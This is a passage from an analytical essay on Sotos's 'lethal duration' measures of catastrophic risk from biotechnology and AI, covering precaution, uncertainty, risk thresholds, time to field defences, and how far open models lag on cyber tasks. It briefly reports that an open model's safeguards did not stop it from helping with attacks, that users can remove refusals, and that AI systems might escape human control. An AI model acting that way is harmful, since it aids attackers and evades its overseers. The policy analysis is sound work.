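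Planning with LD01 is less extreme than Cheney's approach. Cheney was talking about a threat that either existed or didn't, and he wanted to respond to a 1% chance as if it were 100%. Sotos treats 1% as 1% and asks when the accumulated chance will reach that level. At any constant hazard above zero, it eventually will, so a rule that required action against every 1% chance would apply to every such technology. LD01 distinguishes a technology that reaches 1% in ten years from one that takes 10,000.

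The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized Cheney's rule in the book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that forbidding every action with a 1% chance of significant harm would lead to paralysis. Too many actions carry such a chance, and doing nothing may also carry one.

Cheney's rule also leaves out the harm a response can do. Reviewing Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, Jeremy Waldron gives the invasion of Iraq as an example. Many officials thought there was well over a 1% chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which was reason enough to act under the doctrine. The war that followed killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. Sunstein calls dangers that arise from a precaution "substitute risks". For example, a pathogen could escape from a laboratory developing vaccines to defend against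 pandemics.

Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 100. Suppose the end of technical civilization cost only one year of the world's economic output, or roughly $100 trillion. A 1% chance of it would have an expected cost of $1 trillion, which would justify a very large defence programme. If it were certain, spending almost $100 trillion to prevent it would be justified, leaving almost nothing for other dangers.

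In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein argued that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far off. An LD50 of 693 years seems likely to encourage such delay.

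His later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), deals with cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. One rule for such cases, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks the decision should depend largely on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what people give up to avoid it. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

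By this standard, a defence is much easier to justify than a ban. A ban on genetic engineering would sacrifice all the treatments that might come from it. Stockpiles, faster vaccine production and cleaner indoor air cost money, but most would be useful against natural diseases even if nobody misused biotechnology. An LD01 of ten years is therefore a reasonable argument for starting work on such defences, but does not by itself justify stopping the research.

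In his article, Sunstein also doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10% or 60%. A harder problem in calculating an LD01 is therefore that people sometimes know only a range for P. If P for the 10,000 actors is somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a million, the LD01 could be anything from one year to 100. To get a single figure, somebody has to decide how likely each value of P is, and that decision affects the LD50 and the LD01 in very different ways.

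### When nobody knows P

Sotos concluded that letting P vary around an average, instead of using a single number, would always lower the chance of survival and shorten the LD50, so his figures were the best case for any given average. As an extreme example, he gave one actor a P of 1, which reduces every lethal duration to zero.

This is correct for known differences between actors. Suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 actors would never cause the event and the other 5,000 each have a yearly chance of two in 10 million. The average is still one in 10 million, and the LD50 of 693 years is only about 18 minutes shorter. The difference is small because, when individual chances are small, the combined chance is almost exactly their sum. It becomes large only when some actors have a high P.

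The conclusion is wrong if the uncertainty is about a value that all the actors share. Suppose that P is either zero for everyone or two in 10 million for everyone, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Perhaps a civilization-ending weapon is either feasible or physically impossible, and nobody knows which. The average P is again one in 10 million, but the survival probability is now the average of two curves:

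C(y) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.0000002)<sup>10,000y</sup>

If P is zero, civilization is certain to survive, which accounts for the 1. If P is two in 10 million, the hazard rate is 0.002 a year. The accumulated chance of the event over y years is therefore very close to 0.5 × (1 − e<sup>−0.002y</sup>).

The LD01 is the value of y at which this equals 0.01. The part in brackets must then be 0.02, so y = −ln(0.98)/0.002, or 10.1 years. With a known P of one in 10 million, the LD01 is also 10.1 years to one decimal place. But there is no longer an LD50, because there is a 50% chance that the event can never happen, so the accumulated chance approaches 50% without reaching it.

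Sotos based his conclusion on the exponent in the formula for C(y), but for a shared P the exponent has the opposite effect. Because the exponent is large, the chance of survival falls steeply at first as P rises, then levels off. Doubling P therefore reduces survival by less than setting P to zero increases it. If P is known to be one in 10 million, civilization has a 50% chance of surviving for 693 years. If P is equally likely to be zero or twice that, the chance is 62.5%, the average of 100% and 25%.

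Surviving for a long time would also be a reason for optimism here, which it is not when P is known. A civilization that had lasted 693 years could lower its probability that P is the dangerous value from 50% to 20%. (If the event is extinction, this runs into the dispute about whether survivors can treat their own existence as evidence.)

The LD01 barely changes in this example because the accumulated chance over ten years is almost exactly the average hazard rate multiplied by time, and the average is the same. This approximation fails if the danger is concentrated in an unlikely possibility. In the table, P is either zero or the dangerous value shown, and its average is always one in 10 million.

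| Chance that P has the dangerous value | Dangerous value of P | LD01 | LD05 | LD50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 10.1 years | 51 years | 693 years |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 10.1 years | 53 years | None |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 10.5 years | 69 years | None |
| 2% | 1 in 200,000 | 13.9 years | None | None |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | None | None | None |

The last row has no LD01 either, because the accumulated chance always stays below the 1% chance that the danger is real. After 50 years it is 0.993%, which is practically 1%. There is also no LD01 when the chance that the danger is real is below 1%. This is a serious limit on the measure. If the dangerous value in the last row turned out to be correct, civilization would have an even chance of ending within seven years, yet the calculation gives no lethal duration. Anyone who publishes a lethal duration based on an uncertain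 P should therefore also give the upper limit of the accumulated chance.

Treating every possibility as equally likely is also an assumption, and Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary when the only reason is that nobody knows which possibility is correct. This choice affects the LD01 less than the LD50 as long as the average P stays the same, but changing the probabilities usually changes the average.

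### Best guesses and averages

Forecasters who are unsure about P usually pick a middle value. Suppose that P could be one in a million, one in 10 million or one in 100 million, with equal probability. The middle value alone gives an LD50 of 693 years and an LD01 of 10 years. Including all three possibilities reduces the LD50 only to 590 years, but it reduces the LD01 to 2.7 years. The LD01 falls this much because the average P is almost four times the middle value, and the highest of the three possibilities contributes about 90% of that average.

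Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object to the same practice in the Drake equation, because using a single best guess implies complete certainty. In their toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying these guesses gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this would mean about 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 in 10<sup>44</sup>.

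When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The chance that a galaxy is empty is (1 − the chance per star) raised to the power of the number of stars, just as survival under a shared P is (1 − P) raised to the power of the number of actor-years. In both cases, the same uncertain chance applies to every trial, so if it is very low, even billions of trials may produce nothing.

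Best guesses can therefore make a catastrophe seem far more certain over centuries than it is, because they leave out the possibility that P is close to zero. Over a few years, they can make it seem too unlikely, because they leave out the possibility that P is high. Sandberg and colleagues also randomly combined published guesses for each term of the Drake equation and got a median of 100 civilizations but a mean of 53 million. An LD01 depends mainly on the mean, which is determined almost entirely by a few extreme values when the range is that wide.

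The LD01 is still the better choice for planning, because the chance that P is zero hardly affects it if the average P stays the same. However, it requires an estimate of that average, which someone who has worked out only the most likely value of P does not have.

### Why toxicologists avoid the 1% dose

Toxicologists, by contrast, prefer the LD50 because low death rates take many more animals to measure. Estimating a response of about 50% to within a fifth of its value takes around 100 animals, while estimating a response of 1% with the same relative precision takes about 9,500. In a test on 100 animals, a dose that kills 1% in the long run has a 37% chance of killing none.

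In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research tried to measure such a low response directly. It fed a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to study doses that would cause tumours in about 1% of them. This became known as the ED01 study, where ED stands for "effective dose". Repeating it for every chemical would be too expensive, so toxicologists usually test higher doses on fewer animals and extend the dose-response curve to lower doses.

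Extending the curve is safe only if its shape is known. In the ED01 study, liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare at low doses and then increased steeply. A straight line drawn from the high-dose results down to zero would have been about right for the liver but greatly overestimated the danger to the bladder.

For a lethal duration, estimating the low end of the curve requires the least extrapolation. If the hazard rate is known today and changes slowly, the first few years of the curve are almost a straight line, whereas the LD50 may depend on events centuries from now. But the LD01 is no better tested than the LD50, because nobody can check an extrapolation for a civilization the way toxicologists do, by testing more animals.

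### Whether 1% is tolerable

Sotos offered LD01 only as an example of a lower threshold for planning. His model gives no reason to treat a 1% risk as acceptable, and regulators in other fields tolerate far lower risks.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, list some of the limits. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

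A constant hazard rate makes it possible to convert these limits into the time a risk takes to accumulate to 1%.

| Limit or estimate | Event | Rate | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotos's 10,000 actors | End of technical civilization | 1 in 1,000 a year | 10 years |
| British nuclear plants, upper limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 100 years |
| British nuclear plants, lower limit | Same | 1 in 1 million a year | 10,000 years |
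| American aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | 1,100 years of continuous flight |

The hazard rate for Sotos's 10,000 actors is ten times the level British regulators would consider unacceptable for one person's risk of death from a nuclear plant, and the event would affect everyone.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) argued that the limit for a global catastrophe should be much stricter still. He was responding to a debate about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. The theoretical arguments against this were strong, but physicists also tried to put an upper bound on the probability using astronomical evidence, such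 as the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays.

Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years was below two in 100 million and called this a safe limit. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued that, since people are usually averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number.

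Dar and colleagues also claimed that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Lethal durations show why this is wrong. If the true risk were at their limit, the LD01 would be about 5 million years and the LD50 about 350 million, so running the collider for 500 million years would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent based his own limit on British policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a yearly risk far below one in 10<sup>15</sup>. A risk of exactly that size gives an LD01 of 10 trillion years. Kent lowered his limit by another factor of 10 million to account for the future generations who would never live.

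The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation that justified the figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up. A 1% chance is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

Kent partly accepted the objection that his argument leaves out the benefits of taking a risk. This objection is much stronger for biotechnology than for a collider, because genetic engineering may save many lives. Others told him that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than a natural one, such as the roughly one-in-a-billion yearly chance that an asteroid causes human extinction. He replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally justify imposing an avoidable one on other people.

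His limit is also impractical, because nobody could show that biotechnology meets it, so a government could not use it as a test. Physicists could at least use the Moon's 4.5-billion-year record, but there is no comparable record of how people behave when they have the means to end civilization.

Choosing a lower percentile would not solve this problem. For the 10,000 actors, the accumulated chance reaches 0.1% after one year and one in a million after about nine hours. No defence could be ready that soon. If people will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance over 20 years, the hazard rate must fall to about one in 20 million a year. It makes more sense to use LD01 to decide how urgently to build a defence, and to set a separate limit on E times P for the risk people will tolerate.

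### Limits for AI

In May 2024, 16 companies made such a promise about AI at a summit in Seoul, committing to set thresholds above which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by other measures, such as a model's capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had increasingly chosen capabilities, and that none appeared to have a clear limit on the probability and severity of harm it would accept.

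A risk threshold states the limit directly. For example, a company might require that a model not raise the probability of a certain kind of attack by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing the number in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a number has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and relying mainly on tests of those capabilities for the final decision. They think regulators should explore setting the risk thresholds, because companies have less legitimacy to decide what society should tolerate.

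Some more recent rules and assessments still give no numerical probability. California's 2025 law quantifies the harm but describes the risk only as "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's 2026 judgements about chemical and biological weapons concern whether a model can significantly help someone make one, which is evidence about E but does not establish P.

Even a numerical threshold for each model would not guarantee a particular LD01, because hazard rates add up. Suppose regulators allowed each new model to add no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the lethal event. A single model at that limit would have an LD01 of 100 years. With 20 such models in use at once, the LD01 would be five years.

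## Comparing LD01 with the time needed to field a defence

Sotos suggested comparing a technology's LD01 with the time needed to develop a defence against it, because a bad result might push policymakers to speed up the work. Call that time T: the number of years from the start of work on a defence until it is fielded, meaning that people have produced it, distributed it and put it into use. The chance that the lethal event happens first is

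1 − e<sup>−EPT</sup>

This is the accumulated probability over T years from the survival formula, using the usual approximation for small P. It is below 1% if T is shorter than the LD01.

### The risk run while the work goes on

For a defence that takes ten years, the hazard rate EP has to stay below about 0.001 a year. Sotos's 10,000 actors, each with a P of one in 10 million, put the rate almost exactly at that limit. A defence that takes one year allows a rate ten times as high.

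| Time to defence (T) | Highest hazard rate (EP) that passes | Highest P for 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 a year | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 years | 0.002 a year | 1 in 5 million |
| 10 years | 0.001 a year | 1 in 10 million |
| 20 years | 0.0005 a year | 1 in 20 million |

The 1% level is a choice, and nothing special happens when T crosses it. Against the same 10,000 actors, a defence that takes 11 years instead of 10 carries a risk of 1.1%. It is more informative to divide T by the LD01, which gives the approximate risk in percent. A defence that takes half the LD01 carries a risk of about 0.5%, and one that takes three times the LD01 carries about 3%. (The shortcut fails for long delays. At 69 times the LD01, the risk is 50%.)

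Since the risk depends only on the product of E, P and T, halving any one of them has the same effect. If a defence against the 10,000 actors would take 20 years, the risk is 2%. A government could cut it to 1% by finishing the defence in ten years, or by restricting access so that half the actors lose the capability while the work continues.

Part of T may also pass before anyone can cause the event, and that part should be subtracted. If engineers are four years into a ten-year project when the first actors gain the capability, only the remaining six years carry any risk, so EP can be as high as 0.0017 a year.

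A head start is especially valuable in the earlier example based on Esvelt's count. In that example, 30,000 people, each with a P of one in 10 million, still lack the necessary knowledge, and there is a 5% chance each year that somebody publishes it. A government that starts today on a defence that takes ten years to build faces a risk of about 0.6% before it finishes. If it waits for publication, the risk during the ten years of work is 3%.

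This comparison assumes that the defence ends the danger as soon as it is in place. A partly effective defence would only lower the hazard. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, E already reflects the balance between offensive and defensive technology, so an actor whose attack no longer works is no longer counted. Sotos therefore describes a ready defence as a straightforward but challenging way to reduce E markedly.

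### Preparing for an attack and responding to one

T is different from the time needed to respond once an attack has begun. The LD01 measures how much time people can expect to have for preparation before the first attack. Once an attack is under way, the time available depends on how fast the damage spreads, not on the LD01.

Suppose health authorities detect an outbreak at 100 cases and the number doubles every week. After 100 days, or just over 14 doublings, there would be about 2 million cases. At the same pace, the total would pass the world's population after about six months. Real outbreaks slow before then, as people become immune or avoid each other, but a response that takes a year would come too late to prevent most infections.

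Small changes early in such an outbreak have large effects. If the authorities detected it three weeks earlier, they would have the same 100 days to respond, but only 250,000 cases at the end. If masks, cleaner air and fewer gatherings lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, there would be about 14,000 cases.

A response time should therefore never be compared with an LD01. Nearly any response time is short compared with an LD01 of ten years, even if the response would arrive after everybody had been infected. Suppose a country wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of detecting a new disease. T covers the years it spends on the research, the factories and the trial plans. The 100 days come later, and they have to be short enough for the vaccine to arrive before the disease spreads too far. Otherwise the country has no fielded defence, even if it finished building early.

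### From a genome to a vaccinated population

Sotos argues that, unless people can be vaccinated in advance, defenders against a biological attack have to detect it, identify the agent, and develop, test and manufacture a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses. They then have to distribute and administer the doses. Every stage has to succeed before the attack becomes established in the population.

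Inventing a defence can take only a small part of the time needed to field it, as happened with COVID-19. Researchers in China published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days. The first volunteer received a dose in March. Results from large trials came out in November, and on 2 December Britain authorized a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the genome was published. About 11 months later, half of the world's people had received at least one dose. At the end of 2021, fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received one.

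No earlier vaccine that was the first against its disease had come close to this speed.

| Vaccine | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumps | Virus collected from a patient, 1963 | American licence, 1967 | 4 years |
| Malaria | First version of the vaccine, 1987 | World Health Organization recommendation, 2021 | 34 years |
| Respiratory syncytial virus | Discovery of the virus, 1956 | First approval, 2023 | 67 years |
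| HIV | Discovery of the virus, 1983 | None yet | More than 40 years |
| COVID-19 | Publication of the genome, January 2020 | First authorization after large trials, December 2020 | 326 days |
| COVID-19 | Same | Half of the world has had one dose, late 2021 | About 22 months |

The COVID-19 figures measure only the response, which was fast because scientists had already done much of the preparation. They had worked on messenger RNA, the basis of both vaccines, for decades, and had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. By contrast, decades of well-funded research have not produced an HIV vaccine. An estimate of T for an unfamiliar threat therefore has to allow for anything from a year to several decades, and it may be impossible to narrow that range until the threat is known.

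A defence can be developed quickly and still arrive too late. Manufacturers already knew how to make influenza vaccines when a new strain appeared in April 2009, and the United States began vaccinating people that October. But the autumn wave of infections peaked the same month, before most of the doses had arrived.

In 2021, Britain proposed the 100 Days Mission to the other G7 countries. The aim is to have a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production, along with tests and treatments, within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. That is less than a third of the 326 days it took for COVID-19. To meet this target, laboratories would develop prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, and regulators and manufacturers would agree on trial plans and keep production capacity available.

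A smaller outbreak suggests that such preparation can work. In early 2025, researchers in Uganda began testing a candidate vaccine four days after the government confirmed an outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a relative of Ebola. The doses already existed, and much of the planning was done. But the trial needed only a modest number of doses in one country, and a pandemic could require billions. The 100-day target also covers only the time until a vaccine is authorized. For COVID-19, getting vaccines to half of humanity after authorization took longer than all the work leading up to it.

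### Why defences may lag

One objection to Sotos's calculation is that no technology could threaten civilization for long, because somebody would eventually develop a defence and E would fall to zero. He gave several reasons to doubt this, but admitted they were speculative.

Fielding a defence is slow, and somebody still has to decide to use it, correctly and in time, across a whole civilization. An attacker could target that decision process as well as the population. Giving everyone the means to protect themselves and letting them choose when to use it would avoid a central decision, but Sotos thought this would require a level of trust that no government has yet built. People may also have good reasons to refuse protection. In one of his scenarios, they turn down a vaccine because it would prevent a future cancer treatment from working.

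A complete defence might even be impossible, if stopping an attack meant switching off something that every known form of life depends on. Cooper had argued for a more general limit. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every possible computer virus, and Cooper concluded by analogy that no medical treatment could stop every possible invasive organism that copies itself. Sotos was unsure whether the theorem strictly applied to biology, but thought that defence generally lags behind offence in any case. The theorem is also about recognition, and a filter that removes particles from the air does not have to recognize them, so the analogy is a better argument against relying on medicines than against physical protection.

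Sotos's most important reason is that a civilization may face a series of attack types, each of which needs its own defence. He compares them to "zero-day exploits", undisclosed software flaws that governments and criminals collect so that they still have a way in after somebody fixes one. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, a civilization that countered them one at a time would be in danger for a million years.

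Passing the LD01 test is much less reassuring when new types of attack keep appearing. Suppose each new type opens a window of danger that lasts until its defence is ready, and that the risk during each window is exactly 1%. A civilization would then pass the test every time, but its chance of surviving 69 windows would be 0.99<sup>69</sup>, or about 50%.

How many years this takes depends on how often windows open. If a new attack type appears every ten years, 69 windows take 690 years, which is roughly the LD50 for Sotos's 10,000 actors. If one appears every year, they take 69 years. In that second case, if each defence takes ten years to field, about ten windows are open at any time and their hazard rates add. The combined LD01 is then one year, even though each window passes the test when assessed alone.

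The risk in each window falls in proportion to its length. If faster work halved every window, it would take about 138 windows, instead of 69, for the cumulative risk to reach 50%. A defence that prevented nine out of ten windows from opening would help more, because 690 new attack types would have to appear before 69 windows opened.

### Defences that do not depend on the agent

That is the main argument for broad defences, which work against many threats without anyone having to identify them first. Whatever the organism, filters, ventilation and germicidal lamps can reduce the amount of infectious material in indoor air, and good masks protect the wearer. Esvelt therefore recommends protective equipment and cleaner air, together with monitoring for any unfamiliar genetic material that is becoming more common, instead of testing for known diseases.

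Such measures skip most of Sotos's stages because the equipment is already in buildings and warehouses, so nobody has to develop, test and manufacture a new product during the outbreak. Early detection gives people more time to put on masks and start work on a vaccine while there are still few cases, though it doesn't protect anyone by itself. If the disease then spreads more slowly, the vaccine may arrive in time.

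Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, argues in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that broad resilience is worth more than preparation for particular diseases, because engineered pathogens may not resemble natural ones. His examples include surveillance that does not look for a specific agent, wastewater monitoring, vaccine methods that can be adapted quickly, and health services that can expand at short notice.

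Broad defences have their own values of T, and some are long. A government could probably buy and store masks within a few years. Improving the air in most of a country's schools, offices and trains could take decades if owners replace equipment only when it wears out. Masks expire in storage, and people have to be willing to wear them. Cleaner air does little against a disease that spreads through food or by touch. Medicines and vaccines would still be necessary, but masks and cleaner air could provide some protection before they were ready.

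### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized defensive acceleration, the idea of developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. In terms of the LD01 test, this means reducing T without increasing E.

Leigh treats the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that the risk gets worse when capability grows faster than defence. Markets are unlikely to build defences fast enough on their own. A company keeps much of the profit from a more capable product, but a company or country that builds a safeguard also protects its rivals and future generations, who do not pay for it. Politicians get little credit for successful prevention because it is hard to see, and money for preparedness tends to disappear when attention moves elsewhere.

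These are reasons to expect too little spending on defence, which governments can correct for, but not reasons to think that progress as a whole is too fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development usually lowers the total risk of an existential catastrophe. Their simplest model assigns a hazard rate to each level of technology, so if civilization has to pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, moving faster reduces the time it spends in danger.

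The argument only works if safety speeds up as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate after t years is (1 + t)<sup>k</sup> multiplied by (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>. The first factor represents the growing danger from advancing technology, and a higher k means faster progress. The second represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of the technology. If k is 0.5, the total risk over all future time is finite and civilization has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If k is 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero. They also consider risks that come from each new invention rather than each passing year. If every invention carries the same fixed risk, inventing faster brings the danger forward without changing the total.

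Fielding a defence looks more like the safety measures in the counterexample than like the technology. With better computers, researchers may be able to design a vaccine in an afternoon, but they still have to wait for people in trials to be exposed, and builders still have to install the filters. General progress could therefore shorten LD01 faster than it shortens T. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. That approach is close to defensive acceleration.

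Others doubt that even a targeted effort would succeed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because they think some new technologies, such as biological weapons, help attackers far more than defenders. They expect that, with little government intervention, companies will openly release highly capable models that drastically increase the risk from malicious actors. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt the development of dangerous AI.

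They may well be right that attack is easier than defence, and the long list of stages above supports this. But a defence can cost a thousand times as much as an attack and still be worth building, because governments have far more money than most potential attackers, few of whom would ever try. The LD01 test is whether the defence can be ready before the accumulated risk becomes too high. That is doubtful for a vaccine against an unknown agent. Masks and air filters already exist, so the difficulty there is mostly money and organization.

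The sceptics' argument is stronger when E is about to rise sharply. If the LD01 falls from ten years to a few months, hardly any physical defence can be built in time, and restricting access may be the only measure quick enough to help. Restrictions also support defence, because they lengthen the LD01 while they last and people can use that time to shorten what remains of T.

### Adaptation buffers

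Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, suggests a way of combining them for AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that society is not set up to prevent them reliably, but she disagrees that the answer is to keep the relevant models out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

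Her reason is that the cost of matching last year's best AI model falls steeply, even as the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing centre can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

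She therefore proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. For biology, she suggests using it to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease detection, screen orders for synthetic DNA and develop treatments that work against many pathogens. For computing, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, and building the best available AI into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

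Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They recommend adding measures that reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

An adaptation buffer is a head start in the sense used above, so its length can be subtracted from T. Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Companies can keep the most advanced models private for longer, which delays its end, or researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities, which makes it start earlier. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

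She accepts that the plan could fail. Several dangers might arrive at once, during economic or geopolitical turmoil, or infrastructure might prove too hard to secure in time. Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Her argument covers people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

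### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, largely determine when the buffer ends. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block requests and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and users can often remove the model's refusals.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines results from many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months.

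A narrower test in July suggested that open models' lag behind closed ones was shrinking for cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on attacking simulated networks from start to finish. Attacking one network took 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On that network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. This puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

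AISI describes the gap as a short window for defenders to prepare. Its results for the networks are weaker evidence than those for the short tasks, because it used fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. The open models in the study matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking. AISI did not claim to know how soon open models would match those two models.

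Later evidence does not clearly show the gap closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a newer model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, another open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

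Testers can also disagree about how far behind a model is. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The American tests also covered subjects such as mathematics and software development, and the article suggests that the agency may have a political agenda.

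Defenders should plan around the shortest credible lag rather than the average, because one capable open model ends the buffer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A defender who planned around Ergo's lag would be almost three months late.

An open release does not immediately give everyone the capability, though. A report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the lag at about 4.4 months, but open models that fit on a single chip are much further behind. The largest models need far more hardware than most people own. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 specialized chips. A rich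 group could buy or rent this equipment, so the release adds well-funded actors to E first and others later.

A lag of a few months between closed and open models is useful if the defence is quick. Suppose a company needs a year to secure its systems against a new kind of AI-assisted attack and starts when the first closed model can carry one out. If open models follow after four months, the company is exposed for eight months, and the hazard rate has to stay below about 0.015 a year to keep the risk under 1%. If they follow after seven months, it is exposed for five months and the limit is about 0.024 a year. Without any lag, the limit would be 0.01 a year. These figures assume that the closed model's safeguards hold during the lag.

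Subtracting four months from the ten years a defence takes makes almost no difference, so work on it has to begin when the capability is forecast, years before the first model has it. None of these estimates covers biology, where the slowest defences are needed. If open models lag by about four months there too, little of the buffer that Toner thought had already begun may be left.

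## Testing the assumptions behind the result

The formula for lethal durations assumes that actors decide independently, that E and P stay constant, and that a defence either removes an actor from the count or has no effect. All three are false to some degree. Correcting them can lengthen or shorten the durations, and often changes the LD50 far more than the LD01.

Researchers can cite Sotos's model without testing its assumptions. In *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Milky Way Galaxy*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated where and when intelligent life might arise. They cite Sotos among several sources for the idea that intelligent species may destroy themselves, but they did not use or test his figures. They tried fixed chances of self-destruction between 0 and 99% per million years. Even 99% implies an LD50 of about 150,000 years,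 more than 200 times the 693 years that Sotos's model gives for 10,000 actors. In one set of runs, raising the chance from zero to 99% cut the peak number of civilizations from about 5.4 million to 40, so their count depends heavily on the quantity that Sotos tried to estimate.

### Actors who do not act alone

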